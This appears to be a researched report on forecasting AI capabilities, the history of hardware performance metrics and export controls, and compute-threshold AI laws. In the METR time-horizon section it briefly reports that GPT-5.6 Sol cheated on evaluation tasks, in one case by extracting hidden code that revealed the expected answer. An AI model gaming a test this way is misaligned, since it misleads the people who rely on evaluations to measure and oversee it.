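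In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. All-or-nothing scoring gives a long addition with one wrong digit the same score as nonsense, so a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. With partial credit, much of the same progress looks gradual.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model succeeds at each step with probability q, and one failure ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is

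P = q²⁰

The last column below shows the results if the model detects each failed step and retries it once, which raises its success rate per step from q to 1 − (1 − q)².

| Success rate per step (q) | Average steps completed before the first failure | Whole task succeeds | Whole task succeeds, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 12% | 82% |
| 0.98 | 16.3 | 67% | 99% |

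Raising q from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 percentage points to the success rate for the whole task. The next improvement, to 0.98, is slightly smaller but adds 55 points.

This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view of how to forecast. At q = 0.80, a tester who records only completed tasks would see almost no successes, while one who counts completed steps would have seen steady progress from the start. AISI counts steps in this way when it reports the average number completed on The Last Ones. But an attacker who completes 18 of the 20 steps needed to steal a database still has no database, so the harm depends on finishing the whole task and can rise suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly.

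A forecast based on the model alone can miss the effect of its scaffold. As the retry column shows, at q = 0.80 a scaffold that allows one retry per step raises success from 1% to 44% with no further training. Real steps are also not independent, and a single hard step can stop an otherwise capable model, as happened when Mythos Preview got stuck on the office-computing part of Cooling Tower.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews attempts to predict large models from small ones, concludes that a careful choice of metric reduces irregular jumps in performance but does not eliminate them.

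### Predicting a large model from small ones

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate rather than the rate itself, which suits tasks with many steps. If each of 20 steps independently succeeds with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability q²⁰. The logarithm of q²⁰ is 20 times the logarithm of q, which has no sudden jump. The forecast was accurate, but it left out the hardest problems, where a new ability would first appear.

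*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often task scores follow such regular curves. It compared scores on 46 benchmark tasks, taken from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, with each model's loss. A task counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. On each of the other 28, scores either fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

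Even the regular curves held only under particular conditions. Lourie and colleagues found that three things could change the result:

- **The text used to measure loss.** On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another. The order reversed when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages.
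- **The task.** The same two collections gave almost identical curves on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending for a passage.
- **The details of the experiment.** Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in such matters as the number of answer choices.

The 39% is not the share of all abilities that anyone could ever forecast. Some flat results may only mean that the models were too alike. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of loss, but the trend was clearer in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two existing projects, and they expect better methods to help. Still, a developer cannot assume that scores on a hazard test will scale regularly just because loss does.

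Forecasts are easier when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) in which models with equal loss had similar abilities despite differences in size, design and even tokenizer, as long as they had trained on the same data. A developer that trains a bigger model on its usual data is therefore fairly well placed to forecast the model's abilities. If it removes virology papers or adds many security reports, curves from its earlier models may no longer predict the related dangerous capabilities. Pretraining loss also doesn't capture the effects of later reinforcement learning.

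### Forecasting from models that already exist

Outsiders rarely have a developer's series of small models, and training their own is expensive. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead fitted their curves to about 100 public models. They assumed that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities. With a single general ability G, the method has two steps:

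G = a × log C + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(cG + d))

C is training compute. The values of a and b depend on the model family, and c and d on the task. The second equation describes an S-shaped curve, which can make steady progress look like a jump. Four models equally spaced in general ability might score 2%, 12%, 50% and 88% on the same task. Someone who knew only the first two scores might call the third emergent, although all four lie on one smooth curve.

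Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed S-curves and could be predicted from smaller models' results. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. This is encouraging for hazards such as cyberattack, where agent tests are expensive. But an S-curve is hard to fit when every known score is close to zero, because many different curves pass through the same few points.

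The method also cannot forecast a new model family's capabilities until somebody has tested a few of its models, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Using an old family's curve instead would leave out algorithmic progress and make the forecast too low.

Pimpale and colleagues looked for a method that works without this information. They tried predicting scores from training compute or release date, either directly or through a measure of general ability. This measure was either the general factor from a set of benchmarks or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted scores in the next. The table gives the typical error in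 percentage points for leading models on six general benchmarks.

| Starting point | Direct prediction | Through Elo rating | Through general benchmark factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate methods both started from the release date. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that, at least for leading models, the date summarizes growth in compute and improvements in method well. They adjusted the compute figures for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text, so such models do not explain why compute predicted less accurately.

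But release date was the worst predictor of individual models' scores. Across all models, not just the leaders, predictions from release date had a typical error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for the Elo rating and 6.8 for the general factor. The date can help a government guess when some model will reach a dangerous level, but not which of this year's models will do so. The comparison among leaders also rests on few models, and some of the test periods were only two months long.

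### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and Elo ratings to forecast January 2026 scores on three agent benchmarks. They chose release dates because companies no longer published the training compute of most leading models. Their lower forecast assumed a simple scaffold with at most 2 million tokens per run, and their higher one assumed the best public scaffold.

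| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the expert level) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The software forecast was reasonably accurate. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which was still about the best result in January. This score was a little below the higher forecast and far above the lower one.

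Hacking skill improved faster than expected. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best systems would reach 90% on Cybench around December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every Cybench task when given repeated attempts. Repeated attempts make the test easier, so the comparison is inexact. But by May, Mythos Preview was solving all of AISI's longest cyber tasks on every attempt, which also suggests the forecast was too slow.

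Pimpale and colleagues had given two reasons to expect their forecast to be too low. Their method did not account for models trained to reason at length, and few people had yet tried hard to get good results on Cybench. The old scores understated what the models of the time could do, so a curve fitted to those scores also gave forecasts that were too low. The same could happen with any new hazard test.

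### METR's time horizons

METR avoids part of the saturation problem by measuring progress in time horizons, as AISI does for cyberattacks. AISI usually requires 80% success, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives a 50% horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time.

METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

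P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here h is the 50% horizon and s is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a half-hour task. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish much faster than people. It also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks about that long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

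METR's original study, from March 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026, but progress was much faster.

| Model | METR's estimate published | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
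| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 11 hours, or more than 270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, on which the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. The trend has remained exponential, but extrapolating from the original rate would have put a working-week horizon in early 2028.

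The individual estimates have become much less certain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimated times. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ because the model cheated on some tasks, in one case by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. In June METR estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

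The doubling time is less sensitive to these choices. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The paper did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short compared with the others and distort the doubling time.

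A steady doubling time also does not mean ability improves by equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, longer tasks were consistently harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to tasks that take weeks or months assumes difficulty keeps rising with length in the same way, and there is little data on tasks that long.

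Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that horizons on benchmark tasks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Using internal company data, Naam estimated the 80% horizon on employees' real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates that convert general benchmark scores into METR horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR's own results support this argument, since models did worse on open-ended tasks that need judgment. METR also asked models to design evaluations for its research and found none of the evaluations good enough to use.

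This objection matters less for cyberattacks than for laboratory biology, because it is quick to check whether an attack succeeded, much as it is with METR's tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so their trend is no basis for forecasting how well a model could help someone with a pathogen or persuade people politically.

### Which way the forecasts erred

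Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

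| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

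Todd's own forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most people's. But the errors were not all in the same direction. Todd may have overestimated the companies' revenue, and Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. The review also covers a period when progress sped up, and forecasters who adjust to the faster pace could overestimate future progress if it slows.

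People close to the work made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The horizon of one working week that METR reported in November is between the two forecasts, although METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

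Todd attributes part of the underestimation to two errors. The first was assuming a pace halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The second was treating an increase from 2% to 4% on a test as small, when at the bottom of an S-curve it can represent about as much progress as an increase from 10% to 20%. For example, if the best score on a hazard test rises from 2% to 4% in six months, extending a straight line gives 12% two years later, while steady progress along an S-curve gives 42%.

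## What went wrong when computers were judged by one hardware number?

In the 1990s and early 2000s, shoppers compared personal computers by clock speed. From 1991 to 2006, the US government used a formula for theoretical speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to decide which computers needed an export licence. Both scale metrics measured something real about the hardware but became poor guides to what a computer could do.

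### Clock speed

A processor works in cycles, and its clock rate is the number of cycles per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. The time a program takes also depends on two other quantities:

time = instructions × cycles per instruction ÷ clock rate

Instructions are basic steps, such as adding two numbers. Cycles per instruction is an average, and it can be below one because modern chips work on several instructions at once. In this invented example, two chips run the same program of 10 billion instructions.

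| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 2.0 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| Cycles per instruction | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Time | 7.5 seconds | 5.3 seconds |

Chip A has the faster clock, but chip B finishes first because it needs about half as many cycles per instruction. Chip A would need a 2.8 GHz clock to finish at the same time.

Intel's Pentium 4, released in late 2000, resembled chip A. A processor handles each instruction in a series of stages called a pipeline and moves it forward one stage per cycle. Dividing the work into more, shorter stages allows a faster clock. The Pentium 4 had 20 stages, while AMD's competing Athlon had 11, according to InformIT.

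A long pipeline also wastes more cycles. When a program reaches a branch, the processor guesses which path it will take and starts work on the instructions that follow. If the guess is wrong, it has to discard that work, and a longer pipeline has more to discard. Raising the processor's clock speed doesn't speed up main memory, so each wait for data takes more cycles.

Suppose a 1 GHz chip needs 1.6 cycles per instruction: 1 for the work itself, 0.1 for wrong guesses and 0.5 for waiting on memory. Doubling both the number of stages and the clock rate would double the last two figures and bring the total to 2.2 cycles. Each instruction would then take 1.1 billionths of a second instead of 1.6, so the chip would be only 45% faster at twice the clock rate.

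AMD responded by selling its chips under performance ratings. The Athlon XP 1800+ ran at 1.53 GHz but performed about as well as a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4, so it did roughly 18% more work per cycle. InformIT worried that customers would feel misled when they learned the real clock rate.

In July 2001, Apple's Steve Jobs called the belief in clock speed "the megahertz myth" and showed an 867 MHz Power Mac G4 finishing in 45 seconds a task that took 82 seconds on a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. Multiplying time by clock rate gives about 39 billion cycles for the Mac and 139 billion for the Pentium. But Apple had chosen the task, and a blogger complained in USS Clueless' *Megahertz Myth* (2002) that an honest comparison would be "one not done by Steve Jobs". Apple was right that clock speed could mislead, but its demonstrations were weak evidence that Macs were faster in general.

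Heat made the high-clock strategy impractical. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock rate times the square of its voltage, and faster clocks often need higher voltage. If both rise by 20%, power use rises by about 73%. Intel's 2004 version of the Pentium 4 had 31 pipeline stages and ran hotter than its predecessor, but was hardly faster at the same clock rate. That year, Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 and began labelling its processors with model numbers instead of gigahertz. Gigahertz had also become an awkward selling point because Intel's Pentium M laptop chips performed well at low clock rates.

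It is harder to establish whether marketing shaped the Pentium 4's design. Industry analysts were noting by the late 1990s that high clock rates helped sell chips, so Intel had a motive. But there was also a respectable engineering argument for a fast clock. Two Intel engineers, Eric Sprangle and Doug Carmean, calculated in 2002 that even deeper pipelines could double the clock rate of a processor like the Pentium 4 and, with more memory on the chip, improve its performance by 35% to 90%. Because marketing and engineering both favoured a fast clock, we cannot tell from the finished design which mattered more.

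### From peak speed to standard tests

Computer makers also advertised millions of instructions per second (MIPS). This measure accounts for cycles per instruction, but not for how many instructions a program needs. A 2,000 MIPS computer takes five seconds to run a program that needs 10 billion instructions. A 1,500 MIPS computer with a different design can run the same program in four seconds if it needs only 6 billion instructions to do so.

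Peak FLOP per second, the usual measure for supercomputers, is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. The supercomputer Frontier reaches about two-thirds of its peak on Linpack, a test that solves large systems of equations, but less than 1% on HPCG, a test that depends much more on moving data.

The obvious remedy was to time computers on realistic programs. In 1988, computer makers founded the organisation now called the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which released its first set of ten test programs in 1989. For each program, testers divided a reference machine's time by the tested machine's time. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios (the tenth root of their product).

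Manufacturers soon tuned their compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, to these tests. One test, matrix300, spent about 99% of its time on a single line of code. An improved IBM compiler reorganised that calculation and made the test run about nine times as fast. Even if the other nine programs ran no faster, this would raise the computer's overall score by about 25%, because a ninefold gain on one of ten programs multiplies the score by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25.

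SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 set, but the problem returned. In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler included an optimization based on advance knowledge of one test's code and data. SPEC scores were still far more informative than clock speed, partly because SPEC required detailed reports of how each result was obtained and replaced its tests every few years.

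### Export limits in MTOPS

The US government restricted computer exports because fast machines could help other countries design weapons, break codes and manage battles. It needed a rating that officials could check without running any software. In 1991 it adopted a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance, which estimated the maximum speed of a computer's processors in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Operations on shorter numbers counted for less, so a 32-bit operation counted two-thirds as much as a 64-bit one.

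From 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies were in Tier 1, while Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The rules essentially prohibited exports to Tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya.

Apple's Power Mac G4 ran into these rules when it went on sale in August 1999. *Export Controls* (1999), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, lists manufacturers' estimates of 2,469 MTOPS for a 400 MHz G4 and 1,710 for a 733 MHz Pentium III. Only the G4 exceeded 2,000, the important limit for Tier 3. It probably rated so highly because the formula counted its circuits for processing several short numbers at once, which were useful for images and sound.

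Jobs announced that the government had classified the G4 as a supercomputer and had prohibited Apple from exporting it to over 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks and called Pentium PCs "harmless". Apple also said the government had classified the G4 as a weapon, but TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* found that this was untrue.

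Jobs also exaggerated the restriction, which was not a ban. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) required companies to notify the government before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in Tier 3, and to get a licence if the buyer was military. GAO counted 4,092 high-performance computers approved for export to Tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, and only 3.4% had required a licence. Still, giving notice of every sale is a serious obstacle for a mass-market product. According to an Associated Press report quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January 2000, when the notification limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS.

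### Limits that followed the market

The government kept raising the limits as ordinary computers improved. The table shows the level above which sales to civilian buyers in Tier 3 needed a licence.

| Change announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 (in force January 1996) | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

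GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that seven revisions since 1993 had raised the export limits on computer performance nearly a thousandfold. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the limit doubled about every eight months. By 2004, most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Five years earlier, a rating just over 2,000 had been enough to require special notice.

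The White House based these limits on which computers it considered too widely available to control, not on the point at which a computer became dangerous. In 1999, it told Congress that it could not find any level below which computers had no significant military use. In August 2000, for example, the industry expected to sell a 26,000-MTOPS machine within months, so the government set the limit at 28,000.

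The law required the president to assess all military uses of computers below each new limit and their effect on national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 justification discussed only 22 of 172 known military applications. A study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments also could not determine which countries could make productive use of the computers. Without that information, officials could not say how much danger a given MTOPS rating posed.

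The government's forecasts of availability were also unreliable. It justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was making such a server. Officials had relied on information from the computer industry, which wanted higher limits.

### What MTOPS left out

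MTOPS was seriously flawed even as a measure of speed, because it ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory and how quickly parts of a computer could exchange results. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow. GAO overstated the problem slightly when it described MTOPS as heavily, "if not exclusively", dependent on clock rate. In its own figures from the previous year, the 400 MHz G4 was rated 44% higher than the 733 MHz Pentium III.

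Clustering, or linking ordinary computers over a network to work on one task, was a bigger problem. By 2000, people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, although the limit for a single computer was 28,000. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

The 70,000 figure may have overstated what clusters could do. Adding up the machines' separate ratings ignores the time they spend distributing work and waiting for each other's results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best machines designed to work as a unit. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build.

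A 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance computer, but the State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control effectively. Both could be partly right, because only some problems split easily into independent pieces.

A weapons programme also needed more than computing power. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules. Realistic simulations of nuclear explosions require data and software that come partly from actual tests and that few countries have. A fast computer could therefore help an experienced weapons laboratory much more than a beginner, though its MTOPS rating was the same for both.

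A committee advising the Commerce Department considered several replacements for MTOPS. Counting processors was simple, but experts could not agree on what counted as a processor. Linpack scores changed with the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers could get around the intent of any benchmark chosen for the purpose. Other experts suggested requiring licences for computers fast enough to make the list of the world's 500 most powerful. That limit would have adjusted automatically, much like the moving percentile Hooker later proposed for language models.

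### The replacement for MTOPS

In April 2006, the United States switched from MTOPS to Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), after an agreement among the 40 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS made ordinary processors look too powerful compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to long lists of numbers. Counting operations on short numbers could overstate an ordinary system's scientific capability by up to a factor of two.

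The new formula counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. It roughly adjusts for how much of the peak speed each type reaches in practice. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the new limit was 0.75 WT.

In one example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates that a 2.6 GHz AMD Opteron processor, which performs two operations per cycle, contributes 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. The table compares three systems with 1,024 processors each.

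| System | Rating (WT) | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Opteron processors, four per computer, linked by Ethernet | 0.006 | No |
| Cray XT3, Opteron processors linked by Cray's own network | 1.6 | Yes |
| Cray X1E, vector processors | 16.6 | Yes |

The first two systems have the same peak arithmetic speed, but their ratings differ by a factor of 256. For clusters on standard networks, the formula counts only the fastest single computer, so a buyer could add computers indefinitely without raising the rating.

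Officials did this on purpose. They knew that China already had powerful clusters built from ordinary parts, and they wanted to focus on specialised machines that they could still control. This made the rule more practical, but a cluster with a low rating could still be powerful, because the new number combined a machine's speed with a judgment about whether the government could restrict its sale.

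GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the 0.75 WT limit did not fully meet the legal requirements either. The Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### The H800 and the rules on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China based on two measures. The first was processing performance, calculated as trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. The second was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The rule covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on the first measure and 600 gigabytes per second on the second.

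The rule covering both processing speed and the speed of links between chips was more sophisticated than MTOPS, because training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly. But the rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing just one speed. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with the same 16-bit processing speed as its leading H100, but with slower links. It later designed the H20 to fit under the replacement rule.

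| Chip | Processing measure | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Restricted in October 2022? | Restricted in October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | About 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit, and they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Handling the slower links took up some of the chips' processing capacity, but DeepSeek still trained one of the best open models of 2024.

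The October 2023 revision removed link speed from the test, so any chip that reached 4,800 on the processing measure needed a licence. The government also added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to stop companies from selling larger numbers of small, efficient chips instead.

Nvidia's H20 stayed just below the revised limits. It had much less processing power than the H800 but moved data to and from memory faster than an H100, so it suited running trained models, where memory speed often matters more than processing power. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but that summer it said it would grant them. Each revision covered the previous chip, but the formula still left out qualities that customers valued.

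### Do language models fit the pattern?

Sam Altman compared parameter counts with the gigahertz race at an MIT event in April 2023. VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending* quotes him as saying there had been "way too much focus on parameter count". He recalled that chip companies had once all pointed to a big number. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters*, he added that people now hardly care about the clock speed of a phone's chip, although phones are far more powerful than the computers of that era.

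Altman had a reason to play down size, since OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's parameter count the month before. The industry also had not stopped building larger machines. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that Microsoft announced a massive new supercomputer in May 2024, designed to train GPT-4's successor.

Clock rate is a good analogy for parameter count. Intel got higher clock rates partly by accepting less work per cycle. A developer with a fixed amount of training compute faces a similar trade-off, because a larger model can process fewer tokens. Gopher was too large for its training data, and the much smaller Chinchilla outperformed it. Clock rate and parameter count are still useful for comparing systems that differ in little else, such as two speeds of the same processor or two sizes in one model family.

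Training compute is a better metric than clock speed because it combines model size with the amount of data, and increasing it reliably lowers loss. It is also more closely tied to a model's abilities than MTOPS was to a computer's uses, because it measures work that has already gone into a particular model. MTOPS described what a machine might do with software and data that the buyer still had to find, so its closer equivalent in AI is the speed of the chips a company owns.

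A limit on the compute used in each training run can miss what a model gains from a teacher model or from repeated attempts, just as a limit on each computer missed what clusters could do. The MTOPS limits also kept catching harmless desktop computers, and raising them removed those false alarms. Raising a training-compute cutoff would likewise exempt more ordinary models, but it would also let through more dangerous ones, because algorithmic progress is bringing dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller training runs.

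Some of these failures illustrate Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies when people change their behavior to improve a number without equally improving what it is supposed to measure.

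IBM's compiler gains on matrix300 and the H800 are both examples of gaming a metric. The Power Mac G4 is not, because Apple built a faster computer for its customers and exceeded the export limit as a side effect. MTOPS would have become outdated even if nobody had tried to evade it. Secret or frequently changed tests can reduce gaming, but they cannot stop ordinary technical progress from changing what a fixed number means.

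Intel advertised clock speed during the gigahertz race, but leading AI developers now usually keep parameter counts and training compute secret and advertise benchmark scores instead. The commercial pressure to inflate a number therefore falls mainly on benchmarks, as it did on SPEC's tests.

Legal limits on training compute give developers a reason to report less of it. Nvidia could easily comply with the 2022 chip export rule by slowing the links between chips without slowing the arithmetic. AI developers have no equally easy way to lower their training compute figure, unless the counting rules let them leave out the compute used for a teacher model or synthetic data.

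## How have laws based on training compute worked?

Since 2023, the European Union, the US government and three American states have adopted rules that apply once a model's training compute passes a set threshold. The rules require the developer to report, publish or test more than it otherwise would, but they don't ban the model. The extra requirements vary widely between the laws.

### What each threshold triggers

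The European AI Act treats training compute only as evidence of capability. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", mainly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Otherwise, the developer must test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the parameters against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

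The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what officials should consider: parameter count, the size or quality of the training data, training compute, benchmark results, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. The annex doesn't weight these factors or set cutoffs for parameters, tokens or benchmarks, so officials have to use their judgment.

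California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold and a separate revenue test. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Summaries by The National Law Review and others divide the main duties as follows.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who must do it |
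|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Tell employees about their rights as whistleblowers | All frontier developers |
| Publish a framework for managing serious risks | Large ones only |
| Send the state an assessment of risks from using models internally, normally every three months | Large ones only |

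A company with $10 billion in revenue whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations has none of these duties. This exclusion was a late change to the bill. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators made it in response to opponents, along with raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

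New York and Illinois have since adopted much the same definition. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and also required that a model's compute cost at least $100 million, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

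The number 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, a hardware threshold much like the old MTOPS rules.

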